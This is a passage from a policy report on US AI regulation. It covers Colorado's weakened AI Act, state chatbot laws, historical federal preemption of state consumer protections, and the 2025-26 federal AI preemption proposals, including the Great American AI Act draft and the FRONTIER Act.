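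The law also has large gaps. It lists health care and insurance among the decisions it covers, but it exempts most health providers except in their own hiring, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms. Individuals cannot sue under it.

### Where Colorado's law stands in December 2026

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. His office issued a first draft in August and a revised one on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for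 stronger rules.

Even after January 1, the attorney general cannot enforce the law for some time. The court order, Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, also covers any replacement that Colorado passed in the 2026 session, and it sets out these steps:

1. The attorney general adopts final rules.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks the court for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.
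3. The court rules on that request. The order sets no deadline for this.
4. The attorney general may enforce the law against violations that occur more than 14 days after the ruling.

The order does more than delay enforcement. As worded, it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do before the fourth step, even if Colorado wins. By mid-November xAI had not filed its request, and the only new docket entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI may also have less to challenge, because the new law removed many of the provisions it had sued over.

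Enforcement may be light even if the court upholds the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the state's law department $46,190 to carry it out in the first year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuit's main effect was to suspend enforcement. It had little influence on the new law's content, because the working group published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued. It may have hurried the final votes, but legislators already faced the June 30 deadline.

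Federal pressure could have shaped the proposal, since President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticized Colorado's act by name while the working group was still meeting. But Governor Polis already agreed with much of the federal case. He had wanted a narrower law since 2024 and, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

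Companies had complained from the start that compliance would be difficult. In 2024 the Colorado Technology Association told Polis that the act's definition of AI could describe all software, and that rejected applicants might appeal any decision they disliked because they could not know whether a system had discriminated. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the governor and attorney general came to agree that the act was too demanding and hard to enforce. These complaints explain the new definitions better than they explain the removal of impact assessments, because a legislature that only wanted clarity could have kept the assessments and specified what they must contain.

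Only the remaining cause, fear of losing companies, would make this a race to the bottom. When Polis signed the 2024 act, he wrote that he was concerned about its impact on an industry driving technological progress in Colorado. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, later said that Texas and North Carolina would love to have his company, adding, "We might leave." PYMNTS also quotes Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, who called such threats "a scare tactic".

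The software company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, a month before the working group's proposal. It had called the act "onerous and costly" in a public filing, but protesters in Denver had also targeted the company over its work for immigration authorities (The Real Deal, 2026). Polis said it was unclear whether the move would affect any of the roughly 500 jobs at Palantir's Denver office.

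Fear of losing companies probably contributed, since Polis mentioned the industry's prospects when he signed the original act and his office said the replacement would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation". But there isn't enough evidence to call this a race to the bottom. Nobody measured what residents wanted, and both parties supported the new law. Colorado's rules on automated decisions also remain broader than comparable ones elsewhere, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

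### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Other states dropped similar duties before enacting them. In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill resembling Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. He argued that it would discourage jobs and investment and burden small companies most. That is the reasoning behind a race to the bottom, but Youngkin, a Republican, generally favored light regulation and might have vetoed the bill even without competition from other states.

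The first version of a Texas AI bill would also have required reasonable care and impact assessments, but its sponsor replaced it with a much narrower bill, which became law in June 2025. For private companies, the law bans a few uses of AI, including systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal result alone does not prove that intent. An employer whose software rejects older applicants by accident would probably violate neither the Texas law nor Colorado's new one, though it could still face a claim under earlier discrimination laws.

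Connecticut, whose bill at first closely resembled Colorado's, finally enacted an AI law in 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the law's first duties began on October 1. One requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they file the advance notices that federal law requires for large job cuts. This duty gives the public information about AI's effects on jobs but does not limit how employers use AI.

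### California's rules cover fewer tools but give people more choice

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law and cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states' rules in detail in *A view from DC*.

Suppose software scores job applicants, and a recruiter who understands the scores reads every application before deciding whom to interview. Colorado's law applies if the scores affect the result. California's rules do not apply, because the recruiter analyzes the evidence and has the authority to decide. California also exempts most small companies, while Colorado's law covers companies of any size.

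Where California's rules apply, they give people more control than Colorado's. A business must tell people in advance how the tool works, and must generally let them refuse an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Colorado requires only a short notice in advance and offers human review after an unfavorable decision. California also requires covered businesses to assess the privacy risks of using such tools, while Colorado dropped a similar requirement.

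The two states' rules do not contradict each other, so a national employer can satisfy both by using California's longer notice and offering human review to everyone. It still has to work out which tools each state covers, because the rules differ most in their definitions.

### How chatbot laws spread

In May 2025, New York passed the first general law on companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user. California followed in October. Three other states passed narrower laws that year: Utah regulated mental health chatbots, Maine required businesses to disclose chatbots that customers might mistake for people, and Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Colorado passed a broad chatbot law in 2026. By the middle of that year, at least six states had chatbot laws.

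| | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Plan for responding to suicidal users | Required | Required, and published | Required |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | At the start and every three hours | If they could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Required |
| Checking age | Not required | Not required; extra duties apply to users known to be minors | Company must estimate users' ages |
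| Extra protection for minors | None | Reminders to take breaks; limits on sexual content | Limits on sexual content and simulated emotional dependence; privacy tools |
| Reports to the state | None | Every year from July 2027 | Every year |

The Colorado entries follow the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026), in *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI*, called the state's conversational AI law the strongest of its kind for children.

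Each of these three laws was broader than the last, though not on every point. New York requires regular reminders for adults as well as children, while California requires them only for minors. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Governors have also limited how strict the laws can be. On the day he signed California's law, Newsom vetoed another bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots.

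### Why chatbot rules grew while discrimination duties shrank

Harm from chatbots is easier to see than harm from automated decisions. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for California's chatbot law, and legislators could read the messages. But Daily did not know that software had rejected her until a career coach told her, and a single rejection does not prove discrimination.

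Chatbot laws have also drawn support from both parties. Three Democrats and a Republican sponsored Colorado's chatbot law. By contrast, most Republicans opposed the state's 2024 AI Act, which passed the House by 41 to 22. The Justice Department later attacked the idea of preventing unequal results. The December 2025 executive order, however, told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

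Cost probably matters too. A chatbot company can program a reminder once and show it to millions of users, but Colorado's 2024 act would have required many employers and lenders to assess each high-risk system they used every year. Chatbot laws also apply to fewer companies, so fewer lobby against them. Cost is only a partial explanation, because estimating ages and discouraging emotional dependence may also be expensive and drive users away. Newsom's veto suggests that chatbot rules meet more resistance when they restrict the product itself.

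### Do companies change chatbots state by state?

Companies can often vary a chatbot's features and notices by state, and some do. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy but remained available elsewhere.

The largest changes to chatbots have been nationwide. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in every state. Two months later Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which went further than New York or California required. Both companies faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so state legislation was not the only pressure on them.

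## What past federal preemption did to protection

Colorado's legislature weakened its own AI law, but the federal government can also override state rules. It has done so for mortgages, email, food labels, aviation and chemicals. Some of these changes left people with less protection and others with more, depending largely on what federal law required instead.

### The 2004 override of state mortgage laws

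In the early 2000s, many states restricted subprime mortgages, the expensive loans that lenders offer to people with weak credit. Depending on the state, the laws limited fees, early repayment penalties or large final "balloon" payments, or required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. A 1994 federal law set some similar limits, but only on loans so expensive that lenders made almost none.

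In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. It relied on existing banking statutes, so Congress did not vote on the change. National banks instead faced federal guidelines and examinations, which were less strict and harder for outsiders to see. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, so researchers could compare the two groups.

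Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, followed about 1.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2006. They counted a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, house prices and unemployment, among other things. Their result for fixed-rate refinancing loans comes from these steps:

1. Before the override, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 0.653 times as high in states with strong laws as in states without them.
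2. After the override they were about 0.86 times as high, a relative increase of about 32%.
3. Independent companies' loans in the strong-law states also became riskier on the same scale, by an implied 10%, although their rules had not changed. The researchers treated that increase as the effect of market conditions.
4. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so they attributed a 20% increase in the odds of default to the override.

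They found no such effect on loans for buying a home, which makes sense because state laws regulated refinancing more heavily. But they also found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, while the published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reported its most robust results for those loans. Both versions link the override to more defaults in refinancing, but they differ on which loans it affected most, so the 20% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The data left out loans that banks kept instead of selling to investors, and any loan that ended before December 2006.

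*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared national banks in states with and without predatory-lending laws. After the override, banks in the states with such laws made greater use of prepayment penalties, which make it expensive to refinance out of a bad loan. A 2015 draft of the study, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, found that national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to include these penalties, and that the banks' new borrowers had credit scores 40 points lower on average.

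The federal override exempted only some lenders, but it started a race to the bottom that also affected the rest. Where national banks had a large share of the local market, Di Maggio and colleagues found that their competitors began to offer more loans with risky features that state law had not restricted, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the amount they had borrowed. The competitors attracted customers with low introductory rates, and the draft estimated that their loans in these areas became 3.5% more likely to default. Some lenders left state regulation altogether. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters, and other national banks bought independent mortgage companies.

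The banking industry disputes how much this mattered. *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws* (Mason, Kulick and Singer, 2010), which the American Bankers Association supported, cites OCC figures showing that national banks made only about 10% of subprime loans in 2006. Those loans also had lower foreclosure rates than loans from state-regulated lenders. But the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, finds in *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in the states whose stricter laws the OCC had overridden.

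The industry's figures are a good reason to doubt that the override was a main cause of the financial crisis. A later draft by Di Maggio and colleagues attributes only about 10% of the growth in these loan features to the override. But both sets of comparisons suggest that the override harmed the borrowers it affected, even if it played only a small part in the crisis.

Mason and colleagues also give examples of state and local rules that backfired. When San Francisco and Santa Monica banned banks from charging non-customers cash machine fees, banks stopped letting non-customers use the machines. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that federal law overrode the bans. Iowa's similar ban reduced the number of new machines by about 12% in counties along the Minnesota border. Removing strict rules like these can leave consumers better off.

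The two sides disagree less about federal mortgage rules than about the OCC's decision. Mason and colleagues quote the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who wrote in 2008 that the problem was "the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative", not preemption itself. In 2010, after millions of people had lost their homes, Congress supplied an alternative by generally requiring mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. It also narrowed the OCC's power to override state consumer laws.

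### Spam and genetically modified food

In September 2003 California banned companies from sending advertising emails to people who had not agreed to receive them and had no existing business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The ban was due to start on January 1, 2004, but the federal CAN-SPAM Act took effect that day and displaced it.

The federal CAN-SPAM Act lets companies send unsolicited advertising emails until the recipient asks them to stop. It bans false sender information and misleading subject lines. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under it, but ordinary recipients cannot. States kept their power to punish deception in commercial email but could no longer require consent.

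Californians therefore lost a stronger legal right, while people in states without spam laws gained a weaker one. The Californian rule never took effect, so nobody knows how much spam it would have stopped. Many spammers hid their identities or worked from abroad, so Californians would have struggled to sue them. Email filters have probably done more than either law to keep spam out of inboxes.

Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food briefly took effect in 2016. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the federal standard that replaced it as far weaker. The federal standard lets companies disclose genetic modification through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, rather than in words on the package. Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would start only if enough other states did the same, and Congress preempted them before they took effect.

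Shoppers lost information that some of them wanted, although many people thought prominent labels would be confusing. Weakening a legal duty reduces safety only if the duty was preventing harm, and most experts saw no added risk in the food itself, so there is little reason to think anyone became less safe.

### Air safety and nutrition labels

Congress took control of American airspace in 1958, after a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft. It created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, to run what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a uniform and exclusive federal system. Flying became much safer over the following decades. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of federal control, because better aircraft, radar and training also contributed and no state kept its own flight rules for comparison.

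The conflict that led to the 1958 law was also mainly between military and civilian rules, not between the rules of different states. Federal civilian safety rules dated from the 1920s. The law is therefore better evidence for putting one authority in charge of shared airspace than for overriding state safety rules in general. Different reporting deadlines for companies create no danger comparable to the collisions that can happen when pilots in the same airspace follow different rules.

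States still kept a role in aviation. Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that when Congress barred states in 1978 from regulating airline fares and routes, it left in place their laws on subjects such as damaged luggage and airport zoning. Governments and courts took decades to work out who should control aircraft noise, which was hardly an issue when the first airplanes flew.

Food labels are a clearer example of stronger protection. In the late 1980s federal rules required nutrition labels only on foods that had added nutrients or made nutritional claims. Many states considered bills of their own, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. State officials feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave shoppers unprotected. Congress met both concerns in 1990 by requiring labels on most packaged food and letting states enforce the federal rules but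 not change them.

The economist Alan Mathios later examined supermarket sales of salad dressing and found that the fattiest dressings lost market share after the labels became mandatory. The labels appear to have changed what some people bought, but this does not prove that people became healthier. States might have required similar labels if Congress had not acted, so part of the improvement could have come without a federal law.

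### The mixed design of the 2016 chemical law

A 1976 law let EPA restrict dangerous chemicals, but the agency found its powers hard to use. In 1991 a federal court struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. States began to restrict some chemicals themselves, and in 2016 Congress rewrote the law with support from both parties. EPA now has to evaluate chemicals on a schedule and judge whether they are dangerous without considering the cost of restricting them.

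In return, chemical companies got some protection from differing state rules. The process for a high-priority chemical generally works as follows:

1. EPA announces which uses and risks of the chemical it will study. States may not adopt new restrictions on them during the study, but they can enforce the restrictions they already have.
2. The pause ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, which is about three and a half years away at most.
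3. If EPA finds no unreasonable risk, or finds one and issues a final rule to control it, that decision displaces state restrictions on the uses and risks it studied.

States keep the restrictions they adopted before April 22, 2016, and can still require companies to monitor chemicals or disclose information about them. They can also enforce rules identical to EPA's and apply for waivers.

The pause acts as a short moratorium. Residents of a state without an existing restriction may have no protection while EPA studies a chemical, even if their legislature is ready to act. The deadline at least prevents EPA from blocking states indefinitely by not finishing its work.

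EPA has achieved more under the new law. In 2024 it banned the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, 33 years after it lost in court. Nobody has established whether that progress outweighs what states would have done without the pause, so it is too early to call the law a net gain or loss.

### Why a ceiling is harder to correct than a floor

*Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that federal floors and ceilings differ in what happens when the federal government gets a rule wrong. States can exceed a floor that is too low, and lawsuits under state law can uncover harms that regulators missed, but only the federal government can raise a ceiling that is too low.

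Buzbee argues that federal regulation may not protect people adequately because regulators can rely on outdated information, favor the industry they oversee or fail to act. A federal ceiling on state standards is riskier because it leaves nobody else to make up for these failures. The 1967 law on car emissions avoided part of the problem by letting California set stricter standards.

The 1990 nutrition law illustrates his argument because it set a ceiling for packaged food but left restaurants largely to states and cities. In 1994 a consumer group asked the federal government to add trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, to the label. Manufacturers did not have to list it until 2006, and no state could require it sooner. New York City, by contrast, made chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008, and Congress passed a similar national requirement two years later.

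Supporters of ceilings reply that a single rule lets companies plan with confidence. When the Obama administration proposed a federal floor for consumer finance, Mason and colleagues predicted that states would adopt different rules and that banks would pass most of the cost on to customers. Buzbee (2009) accepts that companies under a floor often face several lawmakers and overlapping duties. A speaker in the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* considers the loss of uniformity "well worth the gain in protection", at least in environmental law.

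A floor also lets states strengthen a federal minimum that is too weak, but not relax one that is too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse the federal agencies for nuclear power and medicines of slowing innovation more than safety justifies, and a floor would not address that problem.

The choice between a floor and a ceiling should therefore depend on which mistake is more likely and how much differing state rules cost. A floor is better when new evidence will probably reveal more harm than regulators expected. A ceiling is easier to defend when differences between states are very expensive or, as with flight rules, dangerous in themselves.

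### Congress usually replaces what it removes

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of decisions about new technologies and found that when Congress preempts state law, it typically replaces it with a federal rule and rarely takes over an entire policy area. Deciding on the federal rule often helps Congress see which state powers to remove. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, similarly describes well-designed preemption as narrow and often paired with strong federal rules.

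Bullock considers the 1978 airline law, which cut federal rules along with state ones, a reasonable exception. Congress had decided that neither level of government should regulate a narrow, well-understood subject. The AI moratorium proposed in 2025 was very different because it would have blocked most state rules on a new technology. The airline law also left federal safety regulation in place, so it offers little evidence about removing safety rules.

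Replacing state rules with federal ones was not enough to preserve protection. National banks had federal examiners, email users got the CAN-SPAM Act and shoppers got a federal label, but each replacement was weaker than the strictest state rules it displaced.

### What separates the gains from the losses

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Federal rule compared with the state rules it displaced | Who could enforce it | Could states go further? | What happened to protection |
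|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety, 1958 | One system for all aircraft | Federal government | Not on flight safety | Rose, but for several reasons |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Stronger than most states had | Federal and state governments | Not on packaged food | Probably rose |
| Spam, 2003 | Weaker than California's | Federal and state governments, internet providers | Only against deception | Weaker rights in California; effect on spam unknown |
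| Mortgages, 2004 | Weaker than strong state laws | Mainly federal bank examiners | Not for national banks | Probably fell |
| Modified food, 2016 | Weaker than Vermont's | Federal government | No | Less information, little safety lost |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Broader than most states', but often slower | Federal and state governments | Sometimes | Unclear |

Six cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and they are not representative of all preemption. In five of them, Congress chose when to act. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can reach a compromise with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. A strong federal law may therefore reflect public demand that would have produced strong state laws anyway. The outcomes measured also vary, from loan defaults to sales of salad dressing, and only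 the mortgage studies compare similar companies with and without preemption.

Within those limits, the strength of the federal rule best explains the results. Federal law reduced protection when it required less of companies than a state rule that was preventing harm, and increased it when it required more than most states did. Whether Congress also barred stricter state rules matters less at first, since the nutrition and spam laws both did so with different results, but the twelve-year wait for trans fat labels suggests that it matters more over time.

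Letting states enforce a federal law helps protect people if the law itself is strong. State officials could enforce both the federal nutrition-labeling law and the federal spam law, but they could not use the spam law to make senders get consent, because Congress had not required it.

Preemption's effect on protection also depends on whom it covers and when it starts. The mortgage override exempted some lenders while their competitors remained under state law, which gave the competitors a reason to look for risky loans that state law still allowed. A rule for the whole industry would have avoided that. The chemical law blocks new state restrictions before EPA has decided whether to impose its own, so any delay by EPA prolongs the gap in protection until the deadline passes.

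## The federal AI proposals of 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The three leading bills as of December 2026 would all set federal requirements and let states exceed them. Of the proposals in the table, only the executive order has taken effect.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | For how long | What replaces them | Who enforces | May states go further? |
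|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later cut to five | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | Does not apply | Nothing | Federal lawyers and grant officials put pressure on states | Yes, at the risk of lawsuits and lost grants |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | None unless Congress acts | For Congress to decide | Light federal rules | For Congress to decide | Yes, until Congress acts |
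| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI model development | Three years | Disclosure, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Not on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on disclosure, audits and incident reports, mainly about catastrophic risk | No end date | Federal rules on the same subjects, plus emergency orders | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Not on those subjects |
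| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | No stronger state law | Does not apply | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Mainly a new Commerce Department regulator | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | No stronger state law | Does not apply | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Mainly a new Commerce Department regulator | Yes |

### Attempts to stop state laws without replacing them

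The moratorium, part of a large budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. The wording was broad enough to cover laws on frontier safety, chatbots and hiring. Supporters offered to shorten the ban from ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

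President Trump then wanted the annual defense bill to block state AI laws. Some Republicans sought a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the party left the block out.

Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11, 2025. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes his demand a month earlier for "one Federal Standard". The order could not create that standard, but it gave officials two ways to put pressure on states:

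- **Lawsuits:** the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The department's intervention in xAI's case against Colorado has not yet led to a ruling.
- **Broadband money:** the order told officials to withhold some federal broadband grants from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the administration also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. That makes it hard to isolate the effect of the funding threat. The threat did not stop New York, Connecticut or Illinois from passing AI laws in 2026.

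On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists this as one of seven priorities, along with protecting children and preventing censorship, and calls the administration's overall approach light-touch.

### The June draft offered something in return

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), Trahan joined because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In early June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment, not a bill ready for a vote.

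The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that would need a federal license. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have overseen these auditors. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could have requested the companies' confidential reports and sued under the federal law, so enforcement would not have depended on the federal government alone.

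In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. Trahan's office argued that the time limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

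### What "specifically regulating the development" would cover

The draft defined development as the work a developer does on a model before releasing it. That included choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behavior), and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened afterward, such as how companies offered or used the model, and could enforce laws not specific to AI.

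California's SB 53 would probably have lost most of its force under the draft. It requires developers to explain how they assess a model's dangers and decide whether to use it, and the draft's definition of development covers both. Trahan's office listed SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. SB 53's duty to report incidents after a model's release is harder to classify, because a court might see it as a rule on what happens after deployment.

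Texas's AI law bars companies from developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted those bans on development. Trahan's office said general laws against such material would survive. Texas could also have punished people for distributing or using such a system, so the practical loss might have been small.

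Chatbot laws are the hardest case. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to companies that operate chatbots, not those that train the underlying models. A company can add a reminder that the user is talking to AI without changing the model. But if a law requires a chatbot to avoid certain kinds of conversation, the company may have to fine-tune the model to comply.

Lawyers disagree about cases like this because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". They have to argue from similar wording:

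- **A test of wording:** the federal spam law displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Under a similar reading of the draft, Idaho's law would survive because it does not name model development.
- **A test of effect:** in the slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Under a similar reading, a chatbot law that forced companies to retrain their models would fall.

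Bullock expects courts to look at the effect of a state law, because otherwise a state could avoid preemption by rewording it. This argument is persuasive when companies can obey a law only by changing how they train a model, but less so when they can obey it in several ways, because the draft expressly preserved rules on activities after deployment.

People who followed the draft closely disagreed even about much simpler cases. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, but Trahan's office named that law among those the draft would federalize. The office also expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Bullock's list was longer and included Colorado's replacement law and some of California's rules on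 automated decisions.

### How the July text narrowed preemption

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its other sponsors include two Republicans and two Democrats. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaced the phrase about development with a list of three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The bill also expressly protected state laws on children's safety, on companies and people that use AI, and on state governments' own use of AI.

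| State law | June draft, if courts look at wording | June draft, if courts look at effect | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced | Disclosure and incident reports displaced; whistleblower protection probably kept |
| Texas's AI law | Bans on developing certain systems displaced | Same | Kept |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Kept | Duties that require retraining may fall | Child-safety rules kept; other duties mostly kept |

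A "new" duty could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only one that a state adopts after the bill passes. The second reading would leave SB 53 in force. The sponsors evidently intended the first, since the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork.

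The clause on incident reports was also broader than the other two, because it covered "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without always requiring a risk of catastrophe. If a state required developers to report when their model gave adult patients dangerous medical advice, a developer could argue that the bill preempted that rule. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that drafting problems like this could extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers.

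On its face, the July text would still have let a state ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. But a court could find that the ban obstructed the federal scheme. The bill also barred states from requiring developers to get state approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk.

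The July text would have displaced fewer state laws than the June draft, but permanently. Preemption would also have started before the federal rules were ready. If Congress had passed the text on January 1, 2027, states would have had to stop enforcing their framework rules that day, but large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish a framework under the federal rules. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. The deeper assessments by licensed auditors could have started even later, because developers would have had a year to hire an auditor after the first available one was licensed.

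### Federal duties compared with the state laws

The table compares the two federal texts with the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Duty | June draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Equal to California on the deadline; weaker than New York and Illinois | Stronger than all three |
| Audits | Stronger than all three | Stronger than California and New York; equal to Illinois for most large developers and stronger for the very largest |
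| Penalties | Stronger than all three for violations that continue for many days; weaker than New York and Illinois for a single repeat violation | Same, but with much higher penalties for defying an emergency order |
| Whistleblowers | Weaker than California and Illinois; stronger than New York | Weaker than California and Illinois; equal to New York, which has no such section |

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as California does. It required reports of some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, but not of models deceiving their developers. The July text covered both and shortened the deadline to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. Developers would have had to report a stolen model even if it had not yet caused harm, which the state laws generally do not require.

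The June draft went further than Illinois's annual compliance check by requiring a licensed auditor to judge every six months whether the developer's framework was good enough. Bullock noted that a company that hired an auditor and cooperated might still not have to act on the findings.

The July text split these tasks by company size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge its safety measures at least twice a year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top group. But some developers would avoid an audit that Illinois requires, because the state law applies above $500 million in annual revenue regardless of spending.

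Both federal texts allowed fines of $1 million per violation and treated each day as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report ten days late could owe $10 million. The state limits of $1 million or $3 million per violation look lower, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. A state court could therefore impose total fines above those limits.

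**Whistleblowers.** The June draft protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock argues that this added little for most of those workers, since California already protects such reports, and that it left out people who warn of serious but legal dangers. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix this, but the July text had no whistleblower section. California's and Illinois's protections would probably have survived, because whistleblowing was not one of the three subjects closed to states.

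The July text also added a power that no state law grants, allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This emergency power had a recent precedent. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from public use. The July text would have replaced such improvised decisions with a set procedure that included written findings, a hearing and court review.

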